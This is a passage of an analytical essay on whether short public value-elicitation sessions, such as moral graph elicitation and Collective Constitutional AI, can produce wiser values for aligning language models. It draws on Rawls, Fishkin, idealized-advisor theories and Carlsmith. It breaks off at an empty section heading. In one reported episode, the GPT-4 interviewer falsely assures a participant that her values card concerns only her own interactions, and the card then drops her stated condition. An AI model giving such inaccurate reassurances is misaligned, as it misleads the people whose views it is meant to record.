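# Can short value-elicitation sessions yield wiser values?

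## What the projects ask of people and what they claim

Value elicitation means asking people, by interview, vote or discussion, what they hold important, to guide a decision or a system. Since 2023 a handful of AI developers and research groups have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They recruit members of the public, usually through a survey company, and ask them how a chatbot should behave. Participants have a short conversation with a bot or cast a few dozen votes. One group makes the strong claim that its sessions, which last about 15 minutes, collect the wisest values a population holds.

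### Why developers ask

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, after which it will continue almost any passage in almost any tone. A second stage of training determines which answers it favours. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the resulting values come from a small group of contractors, who take instructions from an even smaller group of company employees.

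The companies do not really dispute this. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in its blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) of the "outsized role" that developers play in selecting a model's values. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) held that no single person, company or country should dictate such decisions. It gave examples that no expert can settle by simply looking up the answer, such as whether an assistant may give medical or legal advice, whom an image generator should show when a user asks for "a CEO", and how a model should treat women's rights where local law or culture differs.

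Klingefjord and his co-authors at the Meaning Alignment Institute have a further reason for asking the public. A model that does exactly what its user wants can do harm even when the user doesn't intend any. Under competitive pressure, a model that helps a user win votes for a party may develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. The researchers would rather have models follow human values, which they regard as a store of collective wisdom about what matters in life. So there are two different motives for asking the public. One is fairness to the people the model affects. The other is the hope of learning something the developers don't know, and only this second motive requires the public's answers to be good.

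### What the answers are for

The answers have to be turned into an alignment target, the statement or data structure that developers train an AI model to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more exactly as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function (a rule that scores the model's outputs) and then approximately optimised in training. Interview transcripts alone are not an alignment target, because they do not determine which answer should score higher when two interviewees disagree.

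The best-known kind of target is a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train a language model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two possible answers to each prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices guide the training. The principles are therefore written as instructions to choose, for instance, the friendliest response. Anthropic's employees wrote the 58-principle constitution that Claude followed in 2023, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

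A moral graph, a different kind of target, is a network of short texts about values, with arrows showing which value participants consider wiser in a given context. Klingefjord (2024) presented it as a kind of alternative to a constitution in a talk also titled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*

The two main projects stopped at different points. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had the public write a constitution, trained a model on it and tested the model. Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph but left training a model on it for later work, so any claim to wisdom in their paper applies only to the graph.

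### Where the projects came from

Several projects of this kind began with grants from OpenAI, whose terms probably encouraged short sessions. In May 2023 the company announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI planned to select the winners in mid-July, which left them about fourteen weeks. It also preferred processes that run online and scale to large numbers, and accepted that these might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

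OpenAI's stated aim, though, went beyond a survey. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides by a transparent method. It defined deliberation as people coming to understand each other's views and reconsidering their own. It suggested less demanding measures of success, including participant satisfaction, shifts in polarization, and scalability. Teams could devise others, but none of these three would show whether anyone had reached a better conclusion.

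Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants, and the winners took very different approaches, described in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The Case Law team held workshops with experts. Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to divide among statements according to how strongly they felt, and Collective Dialogues looked for policies with strong support across polarized groups. The Meaning Alignment Institute's entry, then named Democratic Fine-Tuning, produced the first moral graph. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach values that are harder to change. That is a fair reason to want something better than a survey answer, but OpenAI did not specify how thorough the process must be.

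Collective Constitutional AI began separately, as a project Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP had already started a series of public consultations on AI called Alignment Assemblies. It saw Anthropic's method as a way to train a model on a constitution that the public designs and that "better reflects the public's values".

OpenAI has since run its own exercises on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Six months later, *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of a worldwide sample with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where the two differed. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this work among the public feedback mechanisms in which OpenAI is investing.

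### What a participant does

Participants in the moral graph project pick one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. A language model then uses the interview to write a values card, a short text that lists what the participant attends to when choosing. Finally, the participant reads three short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another and says whether each person became wiser.

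In Collective Constitutional AI, participants opened a web page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and voted on rules through Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. After 30 votes, a participant could add a rule.

| Project | Date | Participants | Time per person | What a participant does | Claim in the project's own words |
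|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph elicitation (first named Democratic Fine-Tuning) | Post 2023, paper March 2024 | 500 Americans | About 15 minutes | Discusses one contentious question with a chatbot, approves a values card, judges three stories | Klingefjord and colleagues: "wiser values are obtained the more participants are added" |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Post October 2023, paper June 2024 | 1,002 US adults | No figure given; people could finish after 40 votes | Votes on proposed rules and may add some | Huang and colleagues, on their goal: behaviour "consistent with a public's preferences" |
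| Collective alignment | August 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | No figure in the summary | Answers a survey on how models should behave | OpenAI: participants "largely agree with the Spec" |

Klingefjord and colleagues give fifteen minutes as the median time in one place and the average in another, while the project's first report gives 15 to 20 minutes. That time covers the whole process, including the interview, any corrections to the card, and the stories, so a typical participant can have spent at most a few minutes on a single judgment of which of two values is wiser.

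The published measure of effort for Collective Constitutional AI is the number of votes. Anthropic and Huang and colleagues both report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people come to 38 each. The 34 may be a slip, since dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements that people submitted gives that number. On either figure, the average participant did roughly what the instructions required. At ten seconds a statement, forty votes would take under seven minutes. The ten-second pace is a guess, and people who wrote their own rules will have needed longer.

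### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim for such a session's output is that it is representative, meaning that it reflects what the wider population would have said. Both main projects claim something like this. Klingefjord and colleagues matched their sample to the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and Huang and colleagues matched theirs by age, gender, income and geography. But Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had both talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had produced spam and confusion. They defend the filter with a March 2023 poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but having heard of a product is a good deal less than having read about it and discussed it. The phrase "roughly representative", from Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional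 AI* (2023), seems about right, and Huang and colleagues avoid any strong claim to speak for the will of the American public.

A stronger claim is that participants endorse the output, meaning they say it represents them or is fair. The moral graph project relies heavily on this claim, and nearly nine in ten of its participants said they felt well represented. Huang and colleagues also report high agreement, but only with individual statements, and a person can agree with most of the statements on a list and still dislike the list as a whole.

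A still stronger claim is that the output is considered, meaning that it expresses judgments people formed with information, time and exposure to opposing reasons. Anthropic describes its exercise as online deliberation, which is misleading because participants read statements and voted rather than arguing a question through. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of possible improvements, where they write that letting participants deliberate with one another "could also yield a more reflective public voice". Klingefjord and colleagues claim more for their moral graph project. Each of their stories contains moral reasoning for the change of value, so in their view people cast an informed vote, and they liken this to deliberative democracy, in which participants learn from each other. The likeness is only partial, because participants meet other people's values on cards and in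 stories that a language model has written, and never talk to the people who hold them.

Of the two main projects, only the moral graph project makes the strongest claim, that its output is wiser than what people would otherwise say. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the 2023 post that reported the first run, describes a process that surfaces the "wisest" moral intuitions of a large population. It also says that a claim to map humanity's wisdom is already plausible with a small graph from 500 people, all of whom were sampled from one country.

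The 2024 paper is more guarded. It calls its results promising and lists among its limitations the American sample and the possibility that a convincing story sways the voter. It also defines "wiser" by the judgment of the person comparing two values, which leaves open whether a value that people rate as wiser actually is. But the paper is still ambitious. One of its six criteria for a good alignment target is that it improves with more participants: if *n* people yield good values, *n* + ε people should yield better ones, including wiser ones. In an ordinary poll, a larger sample makes the result more precise but doesn't make the opinion it measures any wiser. Klingefjord said in his talk that the project wants the "forward edge" of wisdom and not its "fat middle". On that view, accurately representing average opinion would be a failure, so the claim to be wiser is in some tension with the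 claim to be representative.

Collective Constitutional AI does not share this ambition, though it is often credited with it. The two projects ran in the same year, with American participants, and used similar language about democracy and deliberation. Klingefjord and colleagues also judge both by their own six criteria. But Huang and colleagues aimed to make a model's behaviour consistent with a public's preferences, and they say they have no direct measure even of that. The Anthropic memo claims gains in representation, accountability and transparency, but not in wisdom. Collective Constitutional AI draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that the task is to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. The project does not need to claim wisdom, because a fair procedure can find such principles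 with participants who are no wiser than anyone else.

This defence doesn't apply to the moral graph project, whose sessions take about a quarter of an hour, roughly as long as a longish online questionnaire. If the results are wiser than ordinary survey answers, the gain has to come from what the chatbot asks and shows people in that time, or from how the project combines their verdicts afterwards.

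## Three meanings of a better-than-raw opinion

Suppose a retired bus driver takes part in the moral graph project. He picks the question from the Christian girl who is considering an abortion and immediately types that ChatGPT should send her to her pastor. This is a raw opinion, the kind a person gives without preparation, information or discussion. He could do better, perhaps without changing his mind. Philosophers and political scientists have meant three different things by "better", and a fifteen-minute session gets a person much closer to some of them than to others.

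### Considered judgment

The philosopher John Rawls described the most modest standard in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to know whether a reasonable method exists for settling conflicts between people's interests. He compared ethics to inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion, and proposed that the evidence in ethics should be the verdicts competent people reach on particular cases under conditions that favor good judgment. He called these verdicts considered judgments.

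Competence in Rawls's sense is fairly ordinary. A competent judge has normal intelligence, knows what an average person knows about the world, keeps an open mind, tries to allow for their own biases, and can imagine having other people's interests. Rawls refused to define competence by the conclusions a person reaches, because he wanted to use competent people's judgments to support moral principles, and such a definition would make that argument circular. So neither the bus driver's religion nor his answer disqualifies him.

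The judgment itself has to meet seven conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear from the verdict and nothing personal to gain by it, since fear and partiality often get in the way of justice. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one that isn't especially hard, so that people have had a chance to think about similar problems. The judge must first inquire carefully into the facts and give everyone concerned a fair hearing, because a decision made without the facts could be just only by luck. The judge must feel certain of the judgment. It must also be stable, meaning that competent people judge similar cases the same way at other times and places. Finally, the judge must not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls meant to use these judgments to test principles, and a judgment derived from a principle can't test that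 principle.

The bus driver does well on several counts. He has nothing to gain from one answer over another, and he feels sure. But he lacks facts. The girl's message is a single sentence, so he doesn't know her age, how many weeks pregnant she is, what the law allows where she lives, or whether her pastor is a kind man, and he can't find out because she is hypothetical. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases altogether, so on a strict reading no answer to this question is a considered judgment. The interview in the moral graph project partly addresses this problem. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the chatbot can ask participants for a personal story about living by the value they describe. If the bus driver once sent a frightened niece to an older relative for advice, that was a real choice, and he knows how it turned out.

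Rawls gave a shorter version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums it up as ability, opportunity and desire: the person is reasonably well informed, isn't scared or upset, and has no stake that would weaken the wish to decide rightly. Rawls also kept the requirement of confidence, which critics have attacked. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to exclude it in advance. His objection matters for short sessions because they can raise doubts. Suppose the interview leads the bus driver to wonder whether a pastor is the right person after all. Requiring confidence would mean keeping his first answer and discarding his later doubt, although the doubt may be the most valuable thing he takes away.

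A person can also meet all these conditions and still be badly wrong. In the 1971 theory, considered judgments are only the starting point for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments and general principles to each other until they agree. In the demanding version, the person must examine every principle they might plausibly accept, along with all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

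### Considered public opinion

In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin applied a related idea to whole populations when he proposed the deliberative poll. *Considered Opinions*, a study of such polls in Britain, explains that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks now, however little thought lies behind it, while a deliberative poll aims to show what the public would think "if it thought more earnestly and had more information". The method responds to what political scientists call rational ignorance. One citizen's opinion has so little effect on policy that most people have no good reason to spend evenings studying it.

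To create the conditions, organisers draw a random sample to represent the population and question the participants about the issue. In Fishkin's (2018) description, an advisory committee with different points of view sets the agenda and writes briefing materials that aim to be balanced. Participants read them, question experts who disagree with one another, and deliberate. In *Considered Opinions*, they spend several days together in one place. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the experts are there to clarify the trade-offs between policies.

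In a deliberative poll on chatbots, the bus driver would read about the medical options at each stage of pregnancy and what different churches teach. He could ask questions of a doctor and two ministers who disagree. At lunch he might sit between a woman who had an abortion at nineteen and someone who thinks no chatbot should discuss abortion at all. He might go home still believing in the pastor, but he would have considered the alternatives, and we don't know whether he had done that before he typed his first answer.

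Rawls wanted to pick out judgments that are likely to be correct, whereas Fishkin wants to know what a population would think if it had a proper chance to consider the matter. The answer has authority because the people who gave it resemble the rest of the population and had that chance. Fishkin's standard needs no theory of moral truth, and the participants don't have to feel certain or agree. A good deliberative poll could find that the public is still evenly split on what to tell the girl after thinking hard about it.

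### Idealized reflection

The most demanding standard is what a person would conclude with full information, sound reasoning and as much time as they needed. Its best-known form in philosophy is the ideal-advisor theory, which explains what is good for someone, or what they have reason to do, by what an improved version of that person would want.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", by which he meant confronting the desire repeatedly and vividly with all the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's 1986 account, the fully informed self considers what it would want the actual, less informed self to want, rather than simply acting on its own wishes. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and a better informed Lonnie would want him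 to want clear fluids, which are easier on the stomach. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), argued similarly that people have reason to do what they would advise themselves to do if they had all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. He also expected fully rational people to converge on the same advice.

The abortion question involves at least two possible advisors. The bus driver's advisor knows everything relevant and considers what the bus driver should recommend, while the girl's advisor considers what she should do. For a chatbot that has to answer the girl, her advisor seems the better authority. But value elicitation collects the bus driver's opinion, and even perfecting that opinion would not make it the opinion of the girl's advisor.

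In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together", and then follow those wishes where they converge. They might not converge on abortion, and the proposal would then give little guidance about the girl. People still discuss the idea on the forum LessWrong, but its wiki entry, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, says Yudkowsky considered the text obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live.

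Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose a long reflection carried out by people themselves rather than predicted by an AI. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to debate what kind of future would be best before doing anything it could not undo. The bus driver's view of the girl's question would be one early contribution to a debate that might continue for many generations after his death.

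The table shows what a well-designed fifteen-minute session could achieve under each standard. These are judgments of what is possible, and either of the two main projects may achieve less.

| Standard | Condition | In 15 minutes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered judgment | Nothing to fear from the verdict | Yes | No answer brings the participant any penalty |
| | Nothing to gain | Yes | Organisers can pay the same for every answer |
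| | A real and familiar conflict | In part | The girl is fictional, but an interviewer can ask about real past choices |
| | Inquiry into the facts and a hearing for all sides | In part | There is time for a few facts and a few opposing values |
| | Felt certainty | Yes | The participant can simply report it |
| | Stability | In part | Organisers can compare participants, but only a later session shows whether the answer lasts |
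| | No conscious use of a principle | Yes | An interviewer can ask what lies behind a slogan |
| Considered public opinion | Random sample | Yes | Recruitment comes before the session |
| | Balanced briefing | In part | Participants can read a page or two |
| | Questions to competing experts | No | Hearing experts answer each other takes longer |
| | Several days of discussion | No | Participants could exchange a few messages at most |
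| Idealized reflection | Full information, vividly imagined | No | A session can supply only one or two missing considerations |
| | No errors of fact or reasoning | In part | An interviewer may catch an obvious one |
| | Coherent desires | In part | A participant may reconcile two values, but not all of them |
| | As much time as needed | No | The session ends |
| | Having "grown up farther together" | No | This would take a shared history |
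| | Safety from catastrophe and open-ended debate | No | This is a condition of the whole world |

Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim to meet the most demanding standard, coherent extrapolated volition. They think it treats people as black boxes, with an AI observing how they behave and simulating what they might want. Training would then rest on a reward function that nobody can inspect, and any mismatch between it and people's real values could have unforeseen consequences. They would rather "take a snapshot of what humans care about" and train a model to care about the same things, because people can audit a snapshot and trace unwanted behaviour back to it. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolation as an engineering plan, but it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky was right about what better values would be.

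Participedia also uses the word "snapshot" for what an ordinary poll provides, but the word alone understates what the moral graph contains. Each arrow in the graph records what participants think a person would learn by moving from one value to another, so it is a small extrapolation that people have checked for themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a graph built this way can't go beyond the wisdom people already have. They hope that a superintelligent AI might one day propose further arrows that people could still check, which would bring the graph much closer to the kind of extrapolation they reject.

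### Does more idealization give better values?

Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that idealized reflection leads to any definite result. If they are right, the three standards may not fit on a single scale with the bus driver's first reply at the bottom, a short session slightly above it, and idealized reflection at the top.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single advisor could have all the knowledge these theories require. To advise the girl, her ideal self would have to know first-hand what it is like to become a mother now and what it is like not to. If the advisor lives through one life and then the other, the first will affect how she sees the second, and she might give different advice if the order were reversed. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she still has to recall both at the end to compare them, and it is unclear which point of view she would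 do that from.

Defenders can answer that an advisor doesn't need to have lived every life, only to understand the options well enough to compare them. People ordinarily take advice from someone older on this basis. The answer works when one option is clearly worse, as milk is for Lonnie. It is much weaker for the girl, whose choice will affect the standards by which she later judges it.

Connie Rosati raised a different objection in 1995. Taking in as much information as these theories require would transform a person's character, so the girl may reasonably ask why she should care what this stranger wants. Railton's version helps a little, because the advisor's wishes concern the actual girl in her actual situation, but the advisor is still a stranger to her. A year later, Rosati proposed to fix this by also requiring that the actual person would, on ordinary reflection, find the results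 of the ideal circumstances compelling. This gives the actual person a veto, but it also makes the theory depend on her present attitudes, which were supposed to need improvement.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) brings these worries together in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a version of himself with full information, whose brain would have to be roughly the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which are probably not conscious, and can't explain their appeal to a human being. The actual Joe would rather create a field of happy puppies. Carlsmith is criticizing the view that the idealized self's attitudes make something valuable for a person. On that view, no independent fact settles whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

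In another of his examples, closer to ordinary life, a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether her idealized self should have read it depends on whether the novel gives insight or manipulates, but she would call it insight afterwards in either case. The bus driver faces a smaller version of this problem. A moving account by a woman who regrets her abortion might push him one way, and an equally moving account by a woman who doesn't might push him the other, even if neither contains a false sentence.

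Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure. If the choice is based on the person's present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken, and nothing is left to correct them. Basing it on their idealized attitudes is circular, because a procedure is needed to determine what those are. People can easily end up approving of the procedure that shaped their attitudes, as they would after a successful brainwashing.

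Carlsmith takes two replies seriously. The first is that the different procedures may converge, as Smith expected of rational people. That would solve a great deal, but so far it is only a hope. The second is that some disagreement may be tolerable. Hardly any plausible idealized version of Carlsmith wants to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if his possible selves disagree about much else. Likewise, few improved versions of the bus driver would want ChatGPT to mock the girl or lie to her about the law, though they might still disagree about the pastor.

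He concludes that idealized selves can serve as advisors, but that people still have to choose for themselves. People who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes can respond differently. On their view, more information and better reasoning are better evidence about those facts, so if two idealized selves disagree, at least one is wrong. They still have to explain why reflection should lead towards those facts, and which idealized self to trust.

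The objections are strongest against the most idealized versions of a person. Carlsmith readily trusts an imagined "ghost" of himself, who can travel anywhere and has endless patience but is not much cleverer than he is. He grows less confident as the ghost and its copies build civilizations that he can no longer understand. That seems right, and it is modestly encouraging for short sessions. If the bus driver wrongly believes that the girl's pastor has to keep her secret, and then learns the truth, almost every theory will count his revised answer as an improvement, without our needing to know what a vastly idealized version of him would say.

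### Comparative and absolute claims

The dispute leaves open two very different claims a project might make. An absolute claim is that its output is wise, or comes close to what people would conclude on full reflection. A comparative claim is only that its output is wiser than something else, such as what the same people said at the start or what an ordinary survey would have collected.

A fifteen-minute session can't support the absolute claim by appeal to idealized reflection, since it gets no full marks for that in the table, but this doesn't rule out the comparative claim. The economist Amartya Sen made the general argument in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he pointed out that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare two lower ones. If the bus driver moves from "send her to her pastor" to "help her find someone with experience whom she trusts", the second answer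 may well be better, because it covers the case in which she is afraid of her pastor. We can see that without knowing the best possible answer, or whether there is one.

Klingefjord and colleagues mainly make a comparative claim. They describe moral learning as a series of local improvements that need no ultimate foundation. Even "wisest" mostly means the value that ranks above the others in a particular set of submitted cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier talk of mapping humanity's wisdom is much closer to an absolute claim, and the limits of a short session are a strong objection to it.

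But a comparative claim can still be false. In fifteen minutes, the bus driver could correct a mistake or be talked into one, and he may feel equally enlightened either way. The claim therefore needs evidence that his opinion improved, not just that it changed.

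## How a moral graph ranks one value above another

The moral graph project ranks values by its participants' verdicts on the short stories. If the bus driver's card ends up near the bottom and a stranger's near the top, the researchers treat the stranger's value as wiser, so it matters exactly what people voted on.

The Meaning Alignment Institute described its plan on 29 August 2023 in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*. It asked for participants on 20 September and published its results on 24 October, so the trial must have taken place within those five weeks. The plan, the October results and the 2024 paper differ in places, most importantly on the rule that turns votes into arrows.

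### From an answer to a values card

The process begins with a scenario in which it isn't obvious how a chatbot should behave, such as the Christian girl's question about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues would call the bus driver's first answer, that ChatGPT should send her to her pastor, a rule rather than a value. They use OpenAI's GPT-4, with special instructions, as an interviewer to find out what the rule is for.

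The researchers take their idea of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued in 1977 that people use values as a language for evaluating options, so that one option looks noble and another mundane. A value in this sense is a criterion for choosing that isn't merely instrumental. The researchers give the example of picking a restaurant to meet a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. Whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what the person values in the friendship.

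The interviewer asks what the participant pays attention to when choosing, and the researchers call each item an attentional policy. It might ask the bus driver what good thing the rule about pastors is meant to protect. If he gets stuck, it can ask for a personal story, or about someone he admires for living by that value. Once it has a list, it should check that the items matter to him in themselves, not just as means to something else. A second prompt then turns the list into a values card, with a title and a one-line summary above the attentional policies. The participant can ask for changes until the card seems right. 97% of participants got as far as a card.

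To show what a rule like the bus driver's can lead to, the paper pairs "Follow the word of the religious leader" with a real participant's criterion of helping the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. That criterion is much like the bus driver's second answer.

The conversion can also drop a condition that the participant set. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only its interactions with her. She then accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it. The card printed in the paper omits this condition. The chatbot's assurance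 was also wrong, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to train one model for everybody.

Before participants see their cards, software checks whether somebody else has already supplied the same value. It converts each new card's attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for similar cards in a shared pool. A language model then judges whether any of them expresses the same value. To match, two cards must be about equally detailed and direct a person's attention to exactly the same things, and both participants would have to feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about. Any remaining difference must be one that both would put down to an oversight. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

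The 500 participants produced a final graph of 85 cards. Merging similar cards affects the ranking because people vote only on cards from the common pool. For example, merging the bus driver's card about mentors with someone else's card about trusted elders combines votes that would otherwise be split between the two.

Participants also looked at six cards by other people, some written for other scenarios, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are too general to suit one situation better than another. For example, a card about finding wise mentors fits the homework question nearly as well as the abortion question. The graph's arrows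 are based only on the stories, not on these selections.

### What "wiser" means

Under the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. The paper gives two typical reasons this might happen. A may have clarified what was really important about B, or it may balance B adequately with other important values.

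The definition doesn't require A to be the better value in general. Once a father understands that he really wanted his daughter to love music, he might no longer need strictness to get her to practise the piano, but still need it when she runs towards a road. The definition does require him to be able to do without the old value, not just to prefer the new one or find it more pleasant.

The first reason comes from Taylor's *Sources of the Self* (1989). Taylor thought that practical reasoning works by comparison. By examining the move from one position to another, it can show that one is superior without showing that either is correct in some absolute sense. He called the move an epistemic gain if it clears up a contradiction or a confusion, or if it acknowledges something important that the earlier view screened out. He mentions someone confused about how resentment relates to love. Such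 a person may resent his wife and so doubt that he loves her. When he sees that people can feel both, he understands both his old doubt and why it was mistaken, which is a good reason to trust the new view over the old.

Taylor traces this form of argument to biography. People become convinced that a view is superior because they have lived through the change that led them to it. They may still be deceiving themselves, and others can tell them so. The argument is then about how to interpret what the person has lived through.

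Ruth Chang's *All Things Considered* (2004) starts from a different problem. People often judge that one option is better in some respects and worse in others, but better all things considered. Chang, also a philosopher, proposes that a more comprehensive value determines how much each respect counts. This value has the competing values as its parts, and it may not have a name in ordinary language. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a name, respect for the person one is talking to, which can explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't.

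On Chang's account, though, the parts of a more comprehensive value still matter. Someone who respects a friend, for example, still has to care about telling her the truth. A person can therefore choose by the more comprehensive value alone only if it includes what was important in the old one. Otherwise, dropping the old value means losing something. Taylor's account also requires that the change correct an actual error or omission. Together, these two conditions are a reasonable test for any arrow in the graph.

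### Discipline and curiosity

Participants judge stories instead of applying that test themselves. GPT-4 prepares the stories in the background while people are still taking part. It is first prompted to group cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a given pair, it then notes what both values are really about, what became clear about the first value, and how each of that value's attentional policies changes as a result. From these notes it writes a short first-person story. A language model also supplies the context, a phrase such as "When advising someone in distress", which participants see with the story.

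The paper includes one full example, from the homework scenario, in which the ten-year-old spends all his time at his computer. The older value is "Inspiring Discipline". Its card lists what ChatGPT should look for: examples and role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The card for the newer value, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide people towards their passions. GPT-4 decided that both values were really about achievement and personal growth. It wrote that it had become clear that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone.

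In the story, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success and pushed through routines to the point of exhaustion. Then, after a chat with a friend about astronomy, they read eagerly for hours without having to force themselves. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom, and the graph contains an arrow from discipline to curiosity for the context "When motivation is an issue".

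They may well be right about the narrator. But the arrow is meant to help ChatGPT answer a parent, and the story contains no parent, child or homework. The boy in the scenario is presumably curious about whatever is on his computer. His parent is struggling with work that doesn't interest him, which is where people usually think discipline is needed. By the paper's definition, the arrow is correct only if someone who has learned to ignite curiosity no longer needs discipline when motivation is an issue, but a ten-year-old has to learn his multiplication tables even if they bore him.

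The pair also does rather badly on the philosophers' test. Nothing on the curiosity card includes discipline or explains when discipline should come first, so curiosity isn't the more comprehensive value in Chang's sense. The case for a gain in Taylor's sense is better, because the narrator could have mistaken discipline for the thing that mattered when it was really achievement. Klingefjord and colleagues read the change roughly this way, saying that both values point to the same good and that curiosity reaches it more effectively. But whether curiosity is the more effective route to achievement is a factual question about motivation, much better answered with studies of children doing homework than with a vote. Effectiveness is also an odd reason for ranking values that aren't supposed to be merely instrumental.

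The researchers don't connect every pair of values. They distinguish gains in wisdom from shifts in focus, where a person decides that something else is important. Their example of a shift in focus is the move from "Igniting Curiosity" to fostering a healthy family environment, where participants found neither value better. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether two values share an underlying good, and almost any two do if that good is described vaguely enough. Curiosity and a healthy family, for example, could both be about helping a child to flourish.

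### The definition and the vote

Even a much better story would leave a gap between what the researchers define and what they measure.

| | In the definition | In the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Someone who has learned to choose by the new value | A participant who reads about a fictional person |
| What they judge | Whether they still need the old value | Whether the fictional person became wiser |
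| Where the reason comes from | Their own choices | GPT-4's account of the change |
| How long it takes | As long as learning the new value takes | A few minutes at most |

In its October 2023 post, the Meaning Alignment Institute calls the question about wisdom a "proxy" for agreement that the second value is more comprehensive. Klingefjord and colleagues think the stories make voters more likely to understand "wiser" in the intended sense, but acknowledge that they don't guarantee it. A voter could easily answer yes because the narrator of the astronomy story ends up happier and less tired.

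They defend the proxy by saying that participants can evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it themselves. This has some merit, since people notice when a friend or a character in a novel has grown up. Taylor also allows outsiders to dispute a person's account of their own growth. But they need evidence beyond the account to do so, such as what the person did before and afterwards, or how it hurt other people. The voter sees only one paragraph, told from the point of view of someone satisfied with the change. GPT-4 is also prompted to state what was clarified, but not to consider whether anything was, so every story includes a clarification. The effect of this on the votes is unclear.

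The August plan was a little closer to the definition. Participants would have judged whether another value was more comprehensive than the one they had articulated, so they would at least have known the old value from their own lives. In the trial, software chose the three stories nearest in theme to the participant's card, which did not have to appear in any of them. To test directly whether a new value meets the definition, researchers would have to let the bus driver try it for a while, perhaps with his niece, and later ask whether he ever missed the old one, which is hardly possible in a fifteen-minute session.

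### How votes become arrows

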